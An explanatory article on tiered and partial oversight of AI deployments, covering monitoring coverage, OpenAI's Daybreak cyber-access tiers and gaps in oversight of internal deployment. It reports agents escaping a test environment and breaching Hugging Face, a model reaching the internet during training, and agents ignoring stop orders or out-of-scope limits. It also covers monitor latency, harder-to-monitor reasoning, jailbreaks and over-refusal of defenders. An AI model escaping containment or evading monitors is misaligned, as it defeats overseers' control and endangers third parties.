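# Tiered and partial oversight of AI deployments

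## What an oversight tier is and how monitoring can be partial

An oversight tier is a class of AI deployments that share one set of rules on access, monitoring, record-keeping and review. A deployment is any arrangement in which a model is used, such as a public chatbot, a bank's document system, or a coding agent inside the company that built the model. Developers do not monitor all deployments equally, because some uses could do far more damage than others, some customers handle medical or financial records that they are not allowed to share, and close review takes money and staff time. Developers therefore sort deployments by what the model can do, who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting, and decide how much to record and how closely to review each tier.

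Coverage is the share of activity that anyone monitors at all, and a coverage figure means little unless readers know what it is a share of. Suppose a company runs 100 workloads and monitors all but one, an experiment in which a model attempts cyberattacks. The company covers 99% of its workloads, but if most of the expected harm comes from that experiment, it covers less than half of the expected harm. A company with full coverage can still have very little depth of review, which is how closely reviewers examine the activity they monitor. Depth ranges from an automatic filter to a human investigation.

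### Who oversees whom

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they need to reduce a risk. Someone who reads every log but cannot stop anything meets only half of that definition, and the paper warns that such arrangements create an illusion of control.

The developer watches its own models, the staff who run them and the customers who buy access. A customer is typically a company that builds a product on the model or gives the model to its employees, and it watches its own users and agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. Other firms may operate between the developer and the customer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers,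 which serve models or applications to end users. One company can fill several of these roles at once.

A developer knows less about how its model is used with each step between it and the user. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the problem, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It cites earlier research that found developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its customer, and passes the information on. Privacy law and promises to business customers can forbid the deployer to do so.

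Assessors and regulators watch the developer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in late 2026 to give four outside evaluators access to resources such as unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Regulators have so far had less direct access, working through documents and courts. OpenAI has published a governance framework that matches its practices to California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California has also sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

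### The parts of a tier

A tier's rules set out who may use the model and what they must show to get access. They also set the safeguards, which include the requests the model refuses and the filters that block its output. Some tiers deliberately loosen these safeguards. For example, a tier with reduced refusals gives approved users answers that the model would refuse to give others. Developers also loosen safeguards for their own tests, because they can learn little about how well a model could carry out attacks if it refuses to attempt them.

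A tier also determines what the provider logs and how long it keeps the logs. According to the documentation for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automatic classifiers. Approved customers can instead have zero data retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI discards prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. The documentation says these customers are responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies, so they take on part of the oversight.

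Logs are useful only if someone reads them, so the definition of a tier has to include who reviews what and how soon. Real-time review happens during the activity, early enough to block an answer or halt an agent. After-the-fact review uses stored records and can reveal slow patterns that a live check would miss, but by then it can only limit further damage or prevent a repeat. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers study aggregate data over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system.

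Last, someone needs the power to stop the activity. In November 2026 OpenAI described a central service for its research computers that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (*Control Room*). *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job receives an identification number, and whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with the central service whether the job may continue. Once a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the service refuses all further requests from that job. If the service fails, every job loses access to the models. OpenAI uses separate systems to take down the models that serve outside customers.

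Raj also reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job that involves agents. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is unclear how strong this requirement is, because only weeks earlier OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as a goal the company was still working towards.

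### Watching people and watching models

Monitoring can look for misuse, meaning harmful use by people, and for misalignment, meaning unauthorised or deceptive behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples of both. A bad actor might repeatedly probe the safeguards or spread an operation over several accounts, and an agent might carry on after its user has told it to stop.

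Monitoring for misuse and monitoring for misalignment need different evidence. To judge misuse, a reviewer wants to know who is asking, what else they have asked and what they plan to do with the answer. To judge misalignment, the reviewer compares the agent's instructions and permissions with its actions, and may also read its written reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) names a series of layers for detecting misalignment, which Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* outlines. Probes detect patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full transcript and decide whether a human should step in.

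Which kind of monitoring matters more depends on the setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* prioritizes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour during internal deployment (use of a model by the company that built it, whether or not it has released the model), and protection against both misuse and misalignment once outsiders have access. A company that reports extensive monitoring may therefore mean only one of the two kinds.

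### Four ways monitoring can be partial

Some deployments are not monitored at all. This gap in coverage can arise by decision, by contract, or because nobody knew the deployment existed. Participants in NIST's workshops complained of the last case, in which employees with an approved AI tool at work still put certain questions to a personal account, where the employer can't see them.

In other cases the monitor examines only a sample. For one form of data retention on its API, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. Sampling saves money and exposes less private material. It catches common problems much better than rare ones, since a small sample will probably miss a single dangerous request.

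A monitor can also look at every request and still miss a pattern across them if it judges each one alone. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its ZDR service, where the existing safety systems evaluate each interaction separately. A person who splits a harmful project into twenty harmless-looking questions may pass every check. The remedy is cross-session monitoring, the analysis of stored activity across many requests or accounts, but customers choose ZDR to avoid that storage. OpenAI has proposed Private Safety Processing to resolve this conflict. It would keep the content on infrastructure that the customer controls, or encrypt it with the customer's keys, and let automated systems search it for patterns. OpenAI's staff would receive a limited signal about the kind of risk, but not the text.

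Findings can also arrive too late to act on. Gaube and colleagues point out that the time between a warning sign and the possible failure limits what an overseer can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. By OpenAI's own figures, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the test used an incident that the system's builders already knew about.

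A live case followed in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human began to review the alert three minutes later. A stop mechanism that takes 35 seconds adds little to those 18 minutes. Most of the time is spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do about it, and an agent can send a lot of data in 15 minutes.

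### The state of practice

NIST's survey gives the broadest account of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. The security category includes both misuse of the system and deception by the model, so the scheme does not separate the two kinds of monitoring described above.

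The survey found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but very little agreement on how to do it. Practitioners lacked trusted standards, and several were unsure what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly. Each AI incident database uses its own criteria. Participants said that many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms of service, and that monitoring costs rise with long agentic tasks. A further concern in the literature is that human reviewers cannot keep pace with systems at scale. Most tiers rest on the premise that monitoring should follow the level of risk, which the survey presents as an open question.

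These findings reflect practitioners' concerns in the first half of 2025. They are based on notes of anonymous participants' comments and on papers published by June of that year, and they do not measure how much activity anyone monitors. OpenAI described newer internal systems in late 2026, so the largest developers may have closed some of the gaps. The survey contains no evidence that a typical customer could do the same.

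### One request in four settings

Suppose a security engineer finds a suspicious program on a company laptop and asks a model what it does and how it spreads. This is ordinary defensive work, but a criminal would ask the same thing before adapting the program, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the request is defensive. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* makes the general point that a model that helps defenders find software vulnerabilities could also help an attacker exploit them.

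On a public chat service, the prompt and the answer pass through the provider's systems, where an automatic filter can score them. If the provider keeps records, a reviewer can also compare the request with the rest of the account's history. The provider can refuse to answer or close the account, but it cannot easily confirm that the user is a security engineer. Her employer could confirm this at once but cannot see the exchange if she used a personal account. An assessor or regulator learns of the exchange only if the provider has kept a record of it and hands it over.

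With a ZDR account, the positions of provider and employer are nearly reversed. The provider's automatic system checks each request as it arrives, but the text is not kept, so the provider's staff cannot read it or compare it with earlier requests. The employer can keep its own log, knows the employee's job and can ask her what she is doing. With Private Safety Processing, the provider would also learn the category and severity of an alert, while the employer would get the full alert and could choose to share the content in an appeal. However, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for certain models, after written notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. Outside assessors cannot see the conversation unless the customer gives them access.

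Suppose the engineer instead works for the developer and gives the task to an internal agent. The agent might open the file, run it, search the company's code and message a colleague. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news article on OpenAI's safety policy, reports that employees can give internal models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The developer knows who the engineer is, and the main concern becomes whether the agent will do something nobody asked for. The developer can see the prompt, each tool call, the reasoning and the model's internal activity, and it can cut the agent off. But it is overseeing itself, and outsiders see only what it lets them see. Apollo's access includes flagged behaviour and records of interventions, but these alone cannot reveal what the monitors missed.

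In the last setting, the engineer downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run, and uses it to analyse the program on a machine in her office. The developer sees neither the request nor the answer and can't stop either. Her employer can monitor the machine if it has set up logging. An assessor can test a copy of the same model and learn what it can do, but not what this engineer did with it. If she rented a hosted copy instead, the hosting company might be able to monitor her use, subject to its own terms. A participant in NIST's workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Because the model can't be retracted, a developer that later decides it belonged in a stricter tier cannot move it there.

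Many developers and safety researchers think oversight should increase with risk, so that the most capable models and the most dangerous uses get the closest review. Critics answer that in practice the riskiest deployments often get the least oversight, because they are internal to the developer, covered by a confidentiality agreement, or run on someone else's hardware. Customers and governments with secrets to protect argue that confidentiality limits how much a provider may monitor, even when the risk is high.

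## The case for matching oversight to risk

The argument for tiers starts with the fact that a large provider handles far more requests than its staff could read, most of them harmless. Suppose a provider receives a million security-related requests a day, 100 of them from attackers, and its reviewers have time to read 1,000. If the reviewers choose at random, they will find an attacker's request about once every ten days. If the provider can pick out a class of 10,000 requests that contains 80 of the 100, the same reviewers will find about eight a day. This eightyfold improvement is the share of attackers' requests that fall into the class (80%) divided by the share of all requests that do (1%). Tiers also help when computing power is limited, because a provider may be able to run a slow, compute-intensive check on 1% of its traffic but not on all of it. The advantage disappears if attackers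 learn to stay out of the class.

The wording of a cybersecurity request, like that of the engineer's question about a suspicious program, is a poor guide to which class it belongs in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder into a system. The answer could help someone repair the flaws or write an exploit, a program that uses them to break in. A provider with one rule for everyone has to refuse both defenders and attackers or help both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were already meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Helping everyone would give attackers the same skilled help.

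OpenAI argues most fully in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) that the risk of a request depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access, as well as on what the model can do. On this view, a provider can offer a general model widely with its safeguards on, and keep the more dangerous capabilities for people who accept stronger verification and let the provider see more of what they do.

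The case also depends on timing. OpenAI expected in February that several providers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, some of them open-weight. A restriction on one company's model would then delay attackers but not stop them, and the delay helps only if defenders use it to find and repair flaws first. O'Shei (2026), a critic of the programme, still calls restricted access a practical response in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, because an agent that can write working exploits would otherwise invite misuse faster than software maintainers can review their code.

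### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and ran classifiers to look for suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledged that both measures could hinder legitimate security professionals. The pilot eased some of these restrictions for individuals who verified their identity through an automated check, and let a small number of invited organisations ask for more permissive models.

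In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added further tiers. The highest gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) stated the principle that defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly, but that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

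The May version had three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ on a single task. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, to test a repair. At the default level, the system flags the request, or the model offers a harmless substitute such as a program that checks which version is installed. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refuses when the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the top level, responds to that request by building the attack and testing it on a local copy of the vulnerable software. The top two levels differed mostly in what they permitted, since OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not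 intend a large gain in skill.

By then OpenAI was using the name Daybreak for its wider set of security products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the launch to May, and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates it to June. On 10 August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers above the ordinary one. Daybreak Blue was for most defensive work, including reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red was for security staff trying to break into systems with the owners' permission, and for advanced vulnerability research.

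The tiers act on two safeguards, the filters that screen requests to the model and the model's own training, which leads it to refuse some requests even when no filter intervenes. The Blue tier removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time. The Red tier gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared the models on an internal set of requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under the Blue tier. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

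For this kind of request, then, removing the filters had almost no effect, and nearly all of the difference came from retraining. The test shows that Blue and Red users were working with very different tools, but it doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence, because OpenAI chose requests at the offensive end.

### The rules in late November 2026

The table summarises the access rules that OpenAI listed at the end of November. "Standard" means the user has no approval or has left Daybreak switched off.

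| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is eligible** | Anyone with access to the model | Approved individuals aged 18 or over, enterprises and governments | Approved businesses and enterprises; a few individuals by exception |
| **Earlier main models (including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol** | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
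| **GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra** | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users inside a Red-approved organisation or workspace | Reduced refusals |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol** | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| **GPT-5.5-Cyber** | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, existing customers only |
| **GPT-5.6 Cyber** | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
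| **GPT-6 Cyber** | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI can also move a user below the standard level. It trained GPT-6 Astra so that OpenAI can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and have it refuse a wider range of requests that could serve either attack or defence.

**Newer models.** Reduced refusals on the newest general models require Red. OpenAI doesn't explain each row of the table, but it says safeguards should grow with capability, and Astra was a large step up. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges in tests run with OpenAI, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.6 Sol's "High" rating. Removing the same filter from the stronger model therefore releases more dangerous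 help. The dividing line isn't based on age alone, because Blue users get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which belong to Astra's generation.

Access requirements also change over time. In mid-November, OpenAI said that reduced refusals on Astra required Red approval and that it was working to extend them to Blue users. By the end of the month, Blue users in Red-approved organisations could have them. This fits OpenAI's policy of releasing models cautiously and loosening the rules as it learns, although it has not published the evidence for the change.

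Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. An administrator must enable it for particular users or projects, and a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, must then switch it on before making a request. A project is a subdivision of a customer's account with its own API key, the secret code a program uses to gain access. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in the project that every account has by default, so an owner of the whole account has to enable it in a separate, named project. Software in the customer's other projects keeps the standard safeguards.

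The benefit is clearest in a large company. A bank may have 40 security engineers and 3,000 other programmers, and almost none of the programmers need a model that will write exploits. If the bank enables one project for the engineers, a key leaked from another project does not give access to a model with reduced refusals. Requests through the enabled project also have a declared purpose, so OpenAI can compare the user's activity with the work it approved. Enabling a single project is more precise than OpenAI's approach in the summer, when it told customers to reserve an entire organisation or workspace for internal security work.

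Customers may not resell Daybreak access, build it into a product or use it to serve outsiders. Otherwise one approved company could give thousands of unvetted people access to models that refuse less. OpenAI gave a related reason in April, when it warned that it might limit permissive models on third-party platforms because it would know less there about the user, the setting and the purpose. Security companies that want to use the models in their own products can apply to a separate partner programme, which TechRadar says is open to approved firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco. OpenAI does list identifiers for using Blue and Red through Amazon's Bedrock, a third-party platform, but only for models of the GPT-5.6 generation.

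### The extra conditions on GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and approval for Red doesn't include it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI at first limited it to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful if misused. GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly a more permissive version of its parent model, but GPT-6 Cyber is also more skilled. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that it wrote working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on many of the world's servers, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

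An approved organisation must also tell OpenAI which network addresses it will use to reach the model through the API. Someone who steals the project's key then can't use it from another network, though an intruder inside the company's network might be able to. If the project uses zero data retention, the customer must set up Private Safety Processing, the automated pattern search described earlier. Without that search, OpenAI would offer its most capable hacking tool under the arrangement that leaves it the fewest records. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop, adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

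Some of these precautions concern the model's own conduct. An agent that will attack systems on request can do serious harm by attacking the wrong one, and in August OpenAI accepted that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misalignment as well as misuse. It trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that its user sets. ETV Bharat reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model left out-of-scope services alone 99.93% of the time without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That is a failure rate of about one in 1,400, down from about one in 18. The figures come from the developer's own simulations and do not cover users who deliberately give the model an illegal target.

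### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic makes a similar division with fewer tiers. It offers its most capable models in pairs, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has the safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and goes to selected users. Anthropic also applies extra retention rules to what it calls Covered Models.

The scheme grew out of Project Glasswing, a narrower program that Anthropic announced in April. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* says Glasswing gave partners chosen by Anthropic early access to Mythos for defensive security work. It also mentions a report that the White House was encouraging banks to use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities. OpenAI instead takes applications, and said in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend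 themselves". Choosing partners lets a company know each user better, while taking applications can reach defenders it has never heard of.

With Daybreak Blue, as in the Anthropic split, approved users get the same model with some safeguards removed. Ordinary customers keep nearly all of the model's usefulness, and the developer has to train only one model. However, the general version also has the dangerous skills. Anyone who defeats its safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules, gets something close to the restricted version without applying for it. A separately trained model such as GPT-6 Cyber keeps some of the skill out of general release. The protection is only partial, because Astra is also rated "Critical" and is widely available with standard safeguards.

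### What an identity check cannot show

Tiers sort people by identity, but the harm depends on what they do. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes how Max Justicz, a robotics company's technology chief who looks for vulnerabilities as a hobby, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photograph of his driving licence. He then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to search code in which he had once found a bug and find others at least as bad. Within two hours it found a severe flaw that could have let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

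Justicz reported the flaw, and the Debian Project, which maintains the software, fixed it. His case is good evidence for giving independent researchers access. But a dishonest person with a valid licence could also have passed the identity check and sold the result. The check still deters people who fear punishment, because OpenAI would know whom to ban and the police would have a name. It has much less effect on someone in a country that won't prosecute them, or on someone with a false identity.

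OpenAI responds by combining the identity check with account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal declarations by the user, according to its August announcement. It has since stopped accepting applications for Red from individuals, who could apply when the tier opened in August. Fernholz also reports Justicz's impression that OpenAI had recently made Blue less useful for finding vulnerabilities. The verification process has failed at least once. In November, OpenAI said it had corrected a technical fault in the process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their holders to apply again. It did not say how many accounts were involved or what the fault had let through.

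Stolen credentials are a related weakness, because a thief inherits the trust the real user has earned. Individual Blue users must therefore register a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret can't be copied, and it refuses passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager. Users who turn this protection off lose access and must verify their identity again. The key gives strong protection against phishing, where a criminal tricks a user into typing a password into a fake page. It doesn't help if an intruder already controls the user's computer, or if an employee has left an API key in a shared file. The list of network addresses covers the second case. OpenAI describes that list as a condition for GPT-6 Cyber but doesn't mention it among the conditions for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

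### Who gets left out

O'Shei objects that vetting favours companies that can afford compliance contracts, even though those companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers have no security budget. A maintainer might then receive many reports from other people's AI tools without an equivalent tool to sort them and fix the flaws. Justicz's experience supports the point about money, since he told Fernholz that he had spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits.

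Access depends on more than money. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, so a rich company may still fail the review. But independent researchers cannot currently apply for Red at any price, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Individual Blue users also need a paid plan. In April OpenAI promised to use clear and objective criteria, rather than arbitrary decisions, to determine who gets access. Yet its support staff cannot override a failed verification or tell the applicant about the checks behind it. Secrecy makes the checks harder to cheat, but it also leaves an honest applicant unable to show that the decision was wrong.

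OpenAI has responded mainly with subsidies. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches Daybreak for frontline defenders*, reports that it has committed $1 billion over six months to organisations with few security staff, such as water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The money covers access to models and products, training and technical support, and the scheme starts in the United States. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel and, according to ETV Bharat, sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

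These measures partly answer O'Shei's objection. A proposed repair is far more useful to a volunteer than a report alone, although someone still has to check it. A subsidy lowers the price but does not change the rule that keeps individuals out of Red. The maintainers get the strongest model's results when OpenAI decides to look at their project, and otherwise depend on what they can do with Blue.

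OpenAI is also trying to put powerful agents inside products with narrower limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two such products introduced in November. Defense Factory investigates reported flaws and prepares fixes, which engineers review before using. Red Team, which is in early access, tests applications in isolated environments, and a review system controls which applications and addresses its agents can reach. Restricting the targets could make the user's identity matter less, because even a dishonest user could not send the agents outside the permitted boundary. But this would work only if somebody had confirmed that the user was entitled to test the targets inside it.

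A different complaint, which some security professionals made to Fernholz, is that the restrictions hold back defenders but not attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The strength of this complaint depends on how far those models lag behind the restricted ones in capability. If an attacker can download a model nearly as good as GPT-6 Cyber, the tiers delay only the people who obey them. If open models are much weaker, the tiers give defenders a head start, which shrinks as open models improve.

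### When the most trusted users get the fewest refusals

In most of the public service, a refusal is the last barrier between a bad request and a harmful answer. Tiers remove that barrier for the people with the strongest tools. RemoteExploitBench, a newer OpenAI test, shows the same sharp contrast between tiers as the August test. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra under Blue refused them all. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, in which it tried but could not get the exploit to work remotely.

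The model still refuses some requests in the upper tiers. OpenAI says that some safeguards can still apply under Red, and the May version of the programme continued to block credential theft and the use of malicious software. But a request to attack a test server looks much the same whether or not the user owns the server. If the model no longer refuses it, someone has to notice the misuse from other evidence, such as the target's address, the rest of the account's activity or the user's failure to report what they found. The trusted tier therefore needs deeper review than the public one, even though its users have passed more checks.

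OpenAI accepts part of this conclusion. It has promised better monitoring with each expansion, and the check-ins and cross-request analysis for GPT-6 Cyber are steps in that direction. Other precautions depend on the customer. OpenAI advises customers to isolate their agents from the internet and important systems, and to use an automatic reviewer that can block destructive actions. In August it "strongly" encouraged Codex users to adopt that reviewer, but did not say it would require them to. Monitoring may also be getting harder. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra behaved better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour across more than 54,000 simulated tasks, but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions.

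OpenAI has published results from the approved users and its own researchers, including the Linux work and 81 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classed as high severity. Customers have also given favourable accounts. GoDaddy, which registers web addresses, told OpenAI that its developers use Blue to review code and its security team uses Red to simulate attacks, but it gave no figures for time saved or breaches avoided. This is reasonable evidence that the models help defenders, though nearly all of it comes from OpenAI or its customers.

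The evidence on safety is much thinner. OpenAI says that "thousands" of professionals take part in Daybreak. In its main announcements from February to August, it does not say how many applications it rejected, how many approved accounts it suspended or how many attacks it traced to approved users. A low number of known attacks would be hard to interpret without knowing how much of the activity OpenAI monitors and how many planted test cases its monitors catch. OpenAI also does not say in these announcements how often Blue users are still refused help with ordinary defensive work, so outsiders cannot tell how much the programme has reduced the friction that led OpenAI to create it.

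## The case that the most dangerous deployments are watched least

Daybreak's rules apply to OpenAI's customers. The company's own staff and agents work with a new model before any customer does, under rules the company sets for itself and publishes only in part. Critics think oversight of this internal use doesn't match its risk. They claim that, across classes of deployment, oversight falls as expected harm rises. Expected harm is the severity of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the activity in a class.

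Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 generally defend something close to a weak version of this claim, which is that some classes of deployment that carry much of the expected harm get less oversight than safer ones. This applies above all to internal deployment. A company could sort its customers perfectly and still have its largest oversight gap in its internal deployments. The strong version, that a more dangerous class always gets less oversight than a safer one, is false, because OpenAI puts more conditions on GPT-6 Cyber than on its ordinary models.

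The answer also depends on whose oversight one counts. There is strong evidence that outsiders see less of internal deployments than of public ones. The evidence on how closely developers monitor themselves is more limited, and it has changed since 2025.

Researchers disagree about which uses count as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, includes only systems available exclusively to the company that built them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) replies that for most concerns it doesn't matter whether outsiders can use the model too. It counts any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. This second definition suits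 the argument of this section better, because much of the danger comes from what the model can access.

### Developers use their best models first

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company, so testing it just before public release comes too late to prevent such harm. At the time, many developers' safety policies centred on pre-release testing, as did some earlier work by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR argued that this approach suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. But a thief can steal a model's weights, the parameters that define it, as soon as they exist. An employee can misuse the model before release, and an agent can pursue goals that nobody gave it, even during training.

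*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives dates for the internal use of a few models. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, at least six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. Even then Anthropic gave it only to its Glasswing partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. People inside the company had already been using a model that it considered too dangerous to sell widely.

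Delaney and colleagues also think that periods of internal use have become shorter, and cite the three weeks of outside testing that GPT-5 received. The comparison is weak, as they partly acknowledge in a note, because three weeks is how long METR had access to the model, and OpenAI may have been using it for longer.

Developers also have reasons to keep a model to themselves. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers are the scarcest labour in an AI company, so a model that can do their work may earn the company more by speeding up development of the next model than by serving customers. Keeping the model private also denies it to competitors. They predict that developers may use some of their best systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems remain in service. They cite Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a superintelligent system, so every earlier model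 would presumably stay internal. The largest developers do not keep all their models internal, since Fable and Astra are both on general release.

### What an internal agent can reach

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts a customer's chatbot, which cannot run code on the developer's servers, with an internal research agent that may read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call other AI systems. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI had written about 90% of the company's code. Stix and colleagues expected human review to become the bottleneck at such volumes, and thought companies would be tempted to let agents merge their own code.

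Delaney and colleagues list sabotage of the company's research, direct use of the model for a catastrophic attack, and theft of the weights among the harms this access makes possible. An agent that helps prepare training data could plant bad examples that alter the next model. That model might then help train its successor, so the damage could build up over generations without anyone noticing. Stolen weights can't be recalled, and whoever holds them can train away the safety measures.

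People inside the company can misuse the same access. An employee who can edit an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, could tell the agent to put his interests first. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems shape the models the public will use later, so outsiders have a stake in those systems even when every released product is safe.

In April 2025 this part of the argument was largely conjecture, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had no public evidence of what internal systems were allowed to access. The OpenAI policy that IT之家 later described confirms that employees can give internal models such access, but it doesn't show how many agents have it or how often they use it.

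### Tests that remove the safeguards

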